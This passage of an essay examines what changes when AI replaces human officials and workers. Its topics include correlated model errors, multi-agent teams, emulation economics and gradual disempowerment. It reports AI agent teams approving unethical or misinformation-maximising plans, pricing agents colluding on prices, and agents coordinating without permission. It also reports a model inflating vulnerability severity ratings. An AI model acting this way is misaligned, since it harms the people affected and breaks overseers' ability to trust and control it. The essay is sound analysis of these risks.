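Raghavan has since helped write a careful defense of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that the case against monoculture usually assumes that separate decision makers err independently, but people tend to make the same mistakes. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

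This objection does weaken the arithmetic for the appeals panel. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some appeals are harder than others for everybody, which could give the three officials' errors a correlation of 0.2. Under a standard model of varying difficulty, their majority would then be wrong on about 6% of appeals, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. Three copies of an AI that errs on 5% of appeals would be slightly more accurate than that. The two panels would be equally accurate if the correlation between the officials' errors were only about 0.12.

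So the ministry can't tell from the AI's error rate alone whether the full replacement makes the panel less accurate. It would also need to know how often its officials are wrong together, which few employers have measured. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, around twice as many as the nine models, but the estimate is based on answers drawn from a common pool, as if the annotators were interchangeable. It is more certain that the panel would lose dissent. Even with a correlation of 0.2, about four in five of the officials' wrong decisions would be split, while the copies' would still be unanimous.

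Hedden and Raghavan also reject the common worry that people will be shut out everywhere when every employer uses the same algorithm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however the employers choose. They accept that a shared algorithm would shut out more people if each employer hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but they think this doesn't describe hiring, since the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm.

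It does describe disability benefits, which go to everyone who qualifies. Suppose the panel wrongly dismisses the man's appeal and he takes it to a higher tribunal. Three officials with independent errors would repeat the mistake only 2.8% of the time. If the tribunal uses the same AI as the panel and reads the same file, he will almost certainly lose again. Kim and colleagues simulated the same problem in hiring, with 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of that 20% may have been a poor fit for the job rather than victims of a shared mistake.

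Hedden and Raghavan also reply that a single system can include many opinions. In their simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged the estimates of all the separate algorithms hired better people than the separate algorithms did. But those estimates had independent errors, which current models lack. Kohli tried several methods of combining the nine models' votes, and the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models' errors were independent.

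Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that finds good candidates the shared algorithm rejects will profit from hiring them. That is plausible for employers, but a ministry has no rival that gains by paying the people it wrongly turned down.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

So far the members of the panel have only voted. AI agents can also divide up a job and pass work to one another, which allows other kinds of failure. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with "AI organizations", groups of agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal. Most of the team works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly studied.

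The researchers wrote 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was unethical or harmful. In ten of them, the AI worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. These tasks were based on real cases of US agencies taking action against companies. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits, an aim that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software. One program recommended news articles and was scored on how many views they got, and articles containing misinformation tended to get more. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

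Each result received one score for business success and another for ethics. For the consultancy tasks, an AI grader assessed ethics using criteria from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its models. For the software tasks, the researchers measured how much misinformation the program recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. People also rated 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent's proposals averaged 0.72 for ethics and the teams' averaged 0.38. Single agents refused some requests outright, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in the AI grader's scores.

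The transcripts suggested two causes, one of which was the division of labor. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue or searching the web, did them without raising any. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out unverified sources, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model with no such safeguards.

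The other cause was that agents busy with their own part of a proposal ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to those colleagues. In one run of the news task, an agent planned to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve the plan. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the plan without comment.

The researchers tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and the gap didn't depend strongly on the structure. The ethics gap shrank more with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, falling from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.14.

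Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, mostly showed no gap. This isn't reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams had trouble following basic instructions, such as the format for emails. All the models in the study date from 2025, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models. But better training that improved each agent's behavior closed the gap on only some tasks and left it unchanged on another.

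Suppose the ministry splits the panel's work among three agents. The first removes every doctor's letter more than 30 days old, as the ministry instructed. The second summarizes the remaining medical evidence, and the third drafts the decision. Each does its job correctly, but none notices that the panel has stopped reading most of the letters appellants send. A single agent with the complete file would have been more likely to notice.

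Human offices fail like this too, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment didn't include human teams, so it can't show whether a ministry would do worse with AI teams than with its own staff. It does show that a ministry can't rely on one agent's good test results as evidence of how a team of agents will perform.

### Habits that form between agents

Groups can also develop preferences that tests of their members didn't reveal. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if their letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and wasn't told it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single letter, usually by about the fifteenth round.

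Any letter would have worked equally well, but the groups settled on some much more often than others. With two of the four models, agents already preferred certain letters on their first choice, so the group's preference is not surprising. With the other two, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents showed no significant preference on their first choice, but the groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

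The researchers traced the bias by giving agents just two letters to choose from, such as M and Q. After one particular pair of failed matches, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After the same experience with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. So the individual agents were already biased, but the bias appeared only after certain experiences with other agents. Like the official's response to an unlawful instruction, it was in a part of the table that the test never reached.

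The neuron argument doesn't have this problem because a full match of local function would include these responses. The ministry's tests could easily miss them. An AI that reads files on its own might be even-handed when a patient and a doctor disagree about how bad the pain is, but after a year of discussing cases with other AIs, it and its colleagues might routinely side with the doctor. Human panels can develop such habits too.

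Pricing programs, for example, can each do their job well and still leave customers worse off. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review simulations in which such programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. One explanation is that they stop experimenting too soon. A program that tries a lower price a few times and earns less may never try it again, and if its rival has stopped trying too, both prices stay high. In some simulations, forcing the programs to keep experimenting brought prices down.

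A 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, cited by Hadfield and Koh, examined German filling stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with just two competing stations, profit margins rose when both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. A regulator who had studied only the first station to switch in each place would have found nothing wrong. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software. The software is also much older than today's language models, although Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 experiment in which newer AI agents colluded on prices too.

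### Whether better rules can help

People have long used rules to get good decisions from groups with unreliable members. Juries must hear both sides, for example, and auditors may not check their own accounts. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that groups of AI agents need rules designed for them, and begins with a July 2026 incident in which agents meant to work in isolation coordinated without permission. The paper proposes seven principles and applies them to research done by AI. Several would suit the appeals panel. Reviewers should come from different operators and, if possible, different model families. They should record their judgments before seeing anyone else's, and whoever hears a challenge to a decision should be independent of whoever made it. People should keep authority over the group's purpose.

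Törnberg presents the principles as hypotheses and proposes to test them on matched groups of agents that work under different rules. The evidence on shared errors already suggests that using different model families is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In Kohli's test, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each consisted of models from different companies. Recording judgments separately would stop the panel's members from copying one another, but it wouldn't help if they had all learned the same mistake in training.

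Some rules do work under the right conditions. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) gave groups of AI workers puzzles with 12 possible answers and 16 clues, and no worker had enough clues to find the answer alone. The rules determined who received which clues, required each report to be checked against the clue it came from, and put the valid reports in one table. A small model with these rules beat a much larger model without them by 58 percentage points, with the same number of attempts. The small model's success depended on whether the important clues reached the table. When only 36% of them did, it solved 26% of the puzzles, and when all of them did, it solved every puzzle.

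In another of Han's experiments, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. Voting and debate didn't remove the error, because most of the reports agreed. Requiring each claim to match an original record did remove it, and put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one. But rules like this stopped helping when reports couldn't be reliably checked, and they became unnecessary when a stronger model could sort out the evidence by itself. The puzzles were also artificial, with clear right answers.

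On the appeals panel, a rule of this kind would catch some shared mistakes and miss others. If three copies of an AI all find that an appeal arrived late, a clerk or a simple program can compare the date on the form with the deadline. But if all three doubt that a man who can garden for an hour is in too much pain to work at a desk, no record will show whether they are right.

The ministry could also keep one official beside two copies of the AI and send every split decision to a court. In 10,000 appeals, the official would disagree with the copies 1,400 times, and she would be right in 450 cases and wrong in 950. If the court decided all 1,400 correctly, only 50 wrong decisions would remain, compared with 280 under the original panel. (Three officials with independent errors would do better still under this rule, with 10 wrong decisions, but they would send 2,700 cases to court.) With three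 copies of the AI, the rule would send nothing to court and leave all 500 mistakes in place. The official's vote, which could not change any decision under majority rule, would now prevent 450 wrong ones. But no official on the old panel could send a case to court by dissenting, so the neuron argument doesn't cover her new role.

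## Checking speed, copying and cost

So far the ministry's AI has judged some cases differently from the officials it replaced. Suppose the ministry instead installs a brain emulation of the retiring official, a program that reproduces her brain closely enough to behave as she would. It hears the late appeal from the man who was in a coma, refuses the unlawful instruction, and threatens to resign if the instruction is repeated. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but this is the hardest case for anyone who doubts that the neuron argument carries over to a society, because the emulation keeps all of her judgment.

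If the ministry runs one emulation at her old speed and salary, the panel may well keep its organization. But the ministry could also run the emulation faster, copy it or pay less for it. Any of these can change the society around the panel, even if the panel's votes stay the same.

Chalmers's speed loophole doesn't cover running only the emulation faster, because that breaks the condition on relative speeds. Copying the emulation changes the number of components, n, which is fixed in the equations for an organization. Cost has no counterpart in a brain, because neurons don't choose their neighbors by price. Since employers do choose workers by price, a cheaper official changes what other people do next even if every decision on the panel stays the same.

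### Hanson's emulation society

Robin Hanson, who welcomes AIs as our heirs, has written about this case since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that quick, cheap copying of minds would lower wages while total wealth rose. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) describes the society he thinks would follow. To make an emulation, or "em," someone scans a particular brain, records the features and connections of its cells, and builds a computer model that processes signals in the same way. The em remembers the original person's past and can feel happy, sad, eager or tired.

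Hanson explained to Gizmodo what supply and demand would do to an em's pay. If people can build the hardware quickly, the wage for a job falls to

w = h + T/k + p,

where h is the cost of running one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, k is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Suppose the hardware costs $5,000 a year, and training the official costs $20,000 for each year the training stays useful. Leaving out p, a single em costs $25,000 a year. A thousand copies share the cost of training, so each one costs $5,020. The human official can't live on that. She can't win her job back by being better at it either, because every copy is exactly as good as she is.

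Hanson expects trillions of ems, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. Hiring would then resemble buying a product from one of a few main suppliers. In *The Age of Em*, he also predicts that employers would usually copy whole teams, so the ministry could order a panel of three as a set. If it ordered three copies of one official instead, they would share her mistakes. Most ems would exist for one short task and then end. An em of the official could read one file, write the decision she would have made, and stop. But laws on pensions and unfair dismissal would make little sense for a worker who exists for an afternoon.

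Elections would change too, because they rely on nobody being able to produce voters overnight. In a town with 10,000 voters, one em could make 10,001 copies of herself the day before the election and outvote everybody else. Hanson thinks em democracies would probably weight votes by speed. If the weights were proportional to speed, an em would gain nothing by splitting into ten copies that each ran a tenth as fast. But whoever could pay for more hardware would have more votes, even if no voter had changed their mind.

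The minister would have trouble supervising the panel. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so the three months between the panel's reports would last 250 years for its members. He expects an em's working life to last a century or two of experienced time, so whole careers would begin and end between reports. Hanson expects rulers in such a society to run faster than their subordinates, which a human minister couldn't do.

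Yet he also thinks ems would fit into existing social positions much more easily than other robots, and he sees less reason to expect large immediate changes to cities, professions and firms. Both claims can be true if the society is described in broad enough terms. There would still be a ministry and a panel with three seats. But a more detailed description would have to include how many panels there were and whether anyone outside could keep up with them, and in those respects the society would have changed a great deal.

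### Separating the reasoning from the forecasts

Hanson's dates now look wrong. In 2016 he expected the technology for ems to be ready within roughly a century, and thought ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. Experienced researchers had typically told him that their own subfields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years. Ten years later, AI tools can solve important open problems in theoretical computer science, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's thousandfold speed, trillions of ems and economy that doubles every month or faster are also forecasts.

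His argument about wages doesn't depend on these numbers. It assumes that employers can copy workers cheaply and are free to hire the cheapest. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *AI is Acceleration* applies it to any AI that can replace almost all human labor. Wages would fall to what it costs to run the AI, well below what a person needs, so he advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. Governments could prevent this. Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could keep pay higher, and a legal limit on copying would keep skilled workers scarce. Making the copies more faithful would not protect wages.

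In a serious criticism at Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Hanson often infers how ems would behave from how people typically behave, even though employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. If they did, he argues, most of Hanson's detail would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

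This is a strong objection to Hanson's account of ems' leisure and love lives. It doesn't affect his wage argument, but it adds another way that a society could change even if every copy is exact. Suppose 90 out of 100 officials would refuse an unlawful instruction, and the ministry scans all 100 but copies only the ten who would follow it. Every em on every panel would then be a faithful copy of a real official, but none would refuse the instruction.

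### Ninety appeals a week

Cheaper work elsewhere can also change the panel, even if no one replaces its members. Suppose the panel receives 30 appeals a week and decides 30. About 240 cases are waiting at any time, so an appellant waits eight weeks. Then people start using AI to write their appeals. Each appeal is exactly what a good lawyer would have written but costs almost nothing, so the panel now receives 90 a week.

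The backlog now grows by 60 cases a week. Someone who appeals t weeks after the change has to wait

(240 + 60t) / 30 = 8 + 2t weeks.

After six months the wait is 60 weeks, and after a year it is 112. The three officials judge each case as well as before. Many of the new appeals may deserve to succeed, because some people who wrongly lose a benefit never appeal if the form is too hard. But if the man with the back injury appeals a year after the change, he will wait more than two years for his payments to start again.

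The panel could change its rules. If the officials spend 35 hours a week on cases, each case gets 70 minutes. To decide 90 in the same time, they would have to cut this to about 23 minutes, perhaps by dropping the hearing. A fee would reduce the number of appeals, but it would deter the poorest appellants first, including many whose appeals have merit.

The ministry could also automate the panel. Emulations of the three officials, running at three times human speed, would decide 90 cases a week, each the way the officials would have. Suppose one decision in ten goes on to a court that can hear three of these cases a week. The court now receives nine, so its backlog grows by six a week, and it also has to choose between new rules and automation. Automation can spread this way from one office to the next even if nobody objects to how the people there decide.

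### A conference with twice as many papers

In 2026 something similar happened to STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science. Its organizers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. They report about 800 submissions for the 2025 and 2026 conferences. They almost certainly mean 800 for each, since they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 and two similar conferences had just grown by 50% and 66%.

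STOC's public list of submissions showed 1,665 papers after the November 2 deadline. That is about 17 for each of the 99 program committee members, compared with about 8 each if there had been 800 submissions.

The committee had already limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymity and made all submissions public. It also required a video in which an author explains the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Proving a new theorem used to take so much effort that people who submitted a proof could usually explain it, so the committee had little need to check. A proof written by AI may be just as correct, but the person who submits it may not understand it.

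AI may not account for the whole increase. The 2027 conference is part of a larger joint event, which might attract more authors. Researchers who understand their work may also be finishing more of it with AI's help, which would be good for the field but would leave reviewers with just as much to check. Some of the 1,665 papers may have dropped out, because STOC treats any paper without a video by November 16 as withdrawn. But the limit of five papers should have kept the number down. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled to 60,000 in a year, so the cause is probably not specific to STOC.

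Törnberg suggests that whoever operates AI research agents should earn credits by reviewing and spend them by submitting, so submissions couldn't outpace reviews for long. Törnberg warns that people might write superficial reviews just to earn credits. The appeals panel couldn't use this scheme, since nobody would want appellants to decide one another's cases.

### Software flaws that wait for repair

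The volunteers and engineers who maintain open-source software have a similar problem. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search this software for security flaws, reports them privately to the maintainers, and keeps a public ledger of its findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, reviewed the ledger as it stood on November 2, 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes since early September.

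Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows 629 fixes, almost three times as many. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed." Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

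Anthropic's own figure had been 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). So on the more generous count, maintainers fixed 208 flaws in about two months, while the number of reported flaws in the ledger rose by about 2,800, or 13 times as many.

Slow maintainers are only part of the explanation, because patches take a long time to write and recent reports would be waiting even if everyone worked quickly. Of the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, and some of those may be false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. They found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high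 or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Some of the waiting reports therefore need no urgent repair, or no repair at all, but someone still has to read each one to find out. Human review also delays reports before they reach the maintainers. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws Claude had produced.

Maintainers badly need some of the reports in this flood. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that someone at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. The curl team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release up by two weeks.

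Even so, Stenberg says an "avalanche" of reports has overloaded the key maintainers. Since October 26, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but he hopes more people will share the work.

Anthropic is also changing its rules. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers get before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The 90-day period was based on the assumptions that fixes "moved at human speed" and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Anthropic recognizes that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and it offers them suggested patches and free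 access to AI tools. The appeals panel could likewise have changed how it received appeals, as curl's maintainers did with reports, or automated more of its work, as Anthropic is encouraging maintainers to do with repairs.

### Faster parts that societies have absorbed

Societies have coped with much faster parts before. In 1866, a telegraph cable cut the time news took to cross the Atlantic from about ten days by steamship to a day or less. Cotton merchants in New York could learn the price in Liverpool before shipping, so they made fewer expensive guesses, and prices in the two cities moved closer together. Merchants also traded more contracts for future delivery, and in 1870 they founded the New York Cotton Exchange.

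The cotton trade's adjustment to the telegraph is good evidence that a sudden change of speed needn't wreck an institution. But it doesn't support the neuron argument, because the trade coped by reorganizing itself. Merchants who had carried on as if news still took ten days would have lost money to those who read the telegrams.

Electronic trading made buying and selling shares cheaper and faster, but it contributed to the flash crash of May 6, 2010. A large investor used a program to sell a huge number of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. Fast trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, while other buyers withdrew. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, and a few shares sold for a cent. Prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon.

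The programs did what human traders had long done, buying from people in a hurry to sell and soon finding another buyer, but they did it too quickly for anyone to step in. The recovery began after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, which gave buyers a chance to return. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares too.

Cotton merchants had years to adapt to the telegraph, while traders in 2010 had minutes. The appeals panel's backlog builds up over months, so the ministry has time to appoint six more officials and run three panels instead of one. Three panels would keep up with 90 appeals a week and leave people in charge of every decision. But they would triple the salary bill, and an emulation or a good enough AI would cost far less.

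## Checking what depended on people being needed

Suppose the ministry takes the cheapest option and fills all three seats with AI systems that decide every appeal as the officials would have. Appellants notice no difference, but three people have lost their salaries. The surgeon doesn't have to provide for the neurons being replaced, but a society's institutions are supposed to serve the same people who run them. As long as the institutions can't run without those people, they can demand something in return for their work.

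Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment on this leverage. They call an economy, a state or a culture "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they describe two sources of alignment. One is explicit control, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of economies and states to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it.

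### The economy

People in most cities can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, which they spend on things that other people make. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US GDP, the total value of what the country produces, pays for labor, and this share has changed little for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The same dollar can count in both figures, once as a barista's wage and again when she buys groceries. Since most businesses depend on customers who work for a living, they have to make what those customers want.

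Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. An AI that could do almost any mental task might take the new work too. Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods and services, pays $60 in wages, and sells $70 worth to households. If wages fall to $10 and nothing replaces the lost $50, households can buy only $20 worth. More businesses will then profit from supplying AI companies with chips and electricity than from supplying people with coffee.

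The loss of implicit alignment weakens explicit control. A boycott matters less to a company when its boycotters have little to spend, and a strike matters less when the employer can do without the strikers. Current rules may also speed up replacement, because employers pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for people but have few equivalent costs for AI. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

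Kulveit and his co-authors describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even while the economy grows.

### What the official did outside the panel

In a description of the panel alone, the AI takes over all of the official's links to the other members, but a description of the whole society includes many other links that ran through her.

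| With the official in her seat | An AI takes her seat | An AI takes her seat and the state still pays her |
|---|---|---|
| The panel needs her to come to work | No longer | No longer |
| Her work brings in income tax | No longer, though the AI company may pay tax on its profits | She pays tax, but out of the state's own money |
| Local shops sell what she chooses to buy | Less, unless she finds another job | As before |
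| She can strike | No longer | No longer |
| She can vote | As before | As before |

A chip takes over everything its neuron did to the cells around it, but this AI takes over only the official's work on the panel. The ministry could pay the AI a salary and have it shop and strike as the official did, but no ministry would want that. So the handover fails the condition that each part keeps its links to the others. People can lose influence even when the organization stays the same, but here the organization changes too.

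Paying the official anyway is a more realistic proposal, and it would keep the shops in business. But it would reverse the dependence between her and the ministry. The ministry used to need her work, and she could leave if it treated her badly. Under this proposal, she would need the ministry's money, and it would lose nothing if she left.

### The state

Governments have relied on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who saw this reliance as a major reason states became more responsive to their people. A government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order and who have relatives among the people they police.

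Suppose the government in the $100 economy taxes wages and profits at 25%, and all income other than wages is profit. When wages are $60, it collects $15 from wages and $10 from profits. When wages fall to $10, it collects $2.50 from wages and $22.50 from profits. The total is $25 both times, so the finance minister has no reason to worry about revenue. But if everyone had stopped working when wages were $60, most businesses would have stopped too, and the government would have collected very little. If everyone stopped working when wages were $10 and the automated businesses kept running, it would lose only a tenth of its revenue.

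Elections could continue, and the official's vote would count as much as before. But politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones, and voters might find the results too complicated to judge. A government that wanted to ignore voters or restrict their rights would also have less to fear from their reaction.

### Culture

The argument about culture depends on how ideas spread. Until now, every belief or custom has needed people to carry it, which limits how much harm it can do before it dies out with its followers. The Shakers, an American religious group whose members gave up having children, numbered several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century and have now almost disappeared. An idea that AI systems can write down, recommend and pass on to one another doesn't have this limit, so it could keep spreading even if it was ruining the people who believed it.

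Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text that companies used to train later models. A few lines of instructions could then make a model from a different company behave like Sydney. People did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the case doesn't show that a culture can do without people to pass it on.

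The researchers also compare people's possible future with the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture could similarly flourish while having less and less effect on what happens.

### Whether being needed protects people

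David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." History suggests that life can still get very bad for people who are needed. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people, who had almost no protection from them. To have leverage, workers must also be able to withhold their work without facing violence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while depending on people, but they claim that the dependence set an outer limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

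People can also be safe without being needed. The man with the back injury can't work, but the state will pay him a benefit if his appeal succeeds. Most rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working, and politicians rarely dare to cut those pensions. Some of this support comes from compassion and from pensioners' votes, and neither requires anyone to hold a job.

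But workers also have reasons to protect people who can't work. They know they could hurt their own backs and will grow old. The man may have a sister who drives a bus and would strike if the government abolished disability payments. In an automated society, he would have to rely on relatives who were no more needed than he was, and no country has tried that. The closest real cases are countries whose governments are funded by something other than their citizens' taxes.

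### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state is a government that gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, with few of its citizens helping to produce it. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) describes three ways oil could keep such a government undemocratic. The government can tax people lightly and spend generously, so they make fewer demands. It can pay for more soldiers and police. And because the country can earn this money without much education or skilled work, it may not develop a workforce that can organize and bargain with its rulers.

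Ross tested the claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using 2,183 observations, each covering one country in one year. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and asked how well a country's oil exports, as a percentage of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He took account of income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, the country's earlier score and the year. Each percentage point of oil exports went with a score 0.0346 lower. For Kuwait, whose oil exports came to about 46% of GDP, this makes

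46 × 0.0346 ≈ 1.6 points.

Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in other ways that make them less democratic, such as their colonial history. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself, before and after its oil income changed. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

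In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) focused on such comparisons. Using data going back to 1800, they found no evidence that oil or mineral wealth makes countries less democratic. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that resource wealth had helped or made no difference in 45, and might have done harm in the other eight.

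Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept less favorable contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with oil became democracies at almost the same rate as dictatorships without it. After 1980, dictatorships without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The difference is fivefold if a country counts as having oil only when it produces at least $500 worth per person, instead of $100.

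This pattern also held when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time. They add that Haber and Menaldo were wrong to draw conclusions from the 53 resource-rich countries alone. Many of those countries did become more democratic, but the rest of the world did so faster. Without that comparison, we could miss that resource wealth had slowed their progress.

The later study is more convincing about recent decades, partly because it explains why the effect appeared when it did. But the effect isn't universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an article in the Journal of International Affairs, cites research by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

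### How closely an automated economy would resemble an oil state

Oil and AI could both give a government money that doesn't depend on most people's work. The change in the 1970s suggests it matters who receives this money. If the profits from AI went mainly to foreign companies, a government might lose income tax revenue and get little in return. It would then be more like an oil producer of the 1950s than a rentier state. If it taxed or owned the AI companies, its finances would look more like Kuwait's.

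Most of the evidence is about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, but Kulveit and his co-authors worry that existing democracies will stop responding to their citizens. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it remained one when its oil and other fuel exports reached about 13% of GDP. This is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions when AI arrives. But Norwegians still did most of the work in Norway and paid taxes on it, so Norway's example doesn't show whether a democracy can survive when it no longer needs its citizens.

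In another respect, the danger is probably greater with AI than in oil states. A ruler with oil still needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers, and some of them can refuse to cooperate. Iran's government earned huge sums from oil in the 1970s, yet strikes, including by oil workers, helped bring down the shah in 1979. A government whose AI systems ran the oil fields, the offices and the police would not face such strikes.

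The oil states therefore support only the limited claim that governments with less need of their citizens' taxes have been slower to share power in recent decades. They are much weaker evidence that people will become poor, since several rentier states keep their citizens comfortable and Ross's first mechanism depends on generous spending. Foreign workers do much of the labor in the Gulf but can't vote there, which also shows that doing essential work doesn't guarantee rights.

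### The aristocrats who stayed rich

Losing power might not hurt people. Matthew Barnett argued this in January 2025, in a comment on the forum post presenting Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people became better off. If the economy keeps growing, he argues, people and AIs can both gain from trade, even if AIs end up with most of the power.

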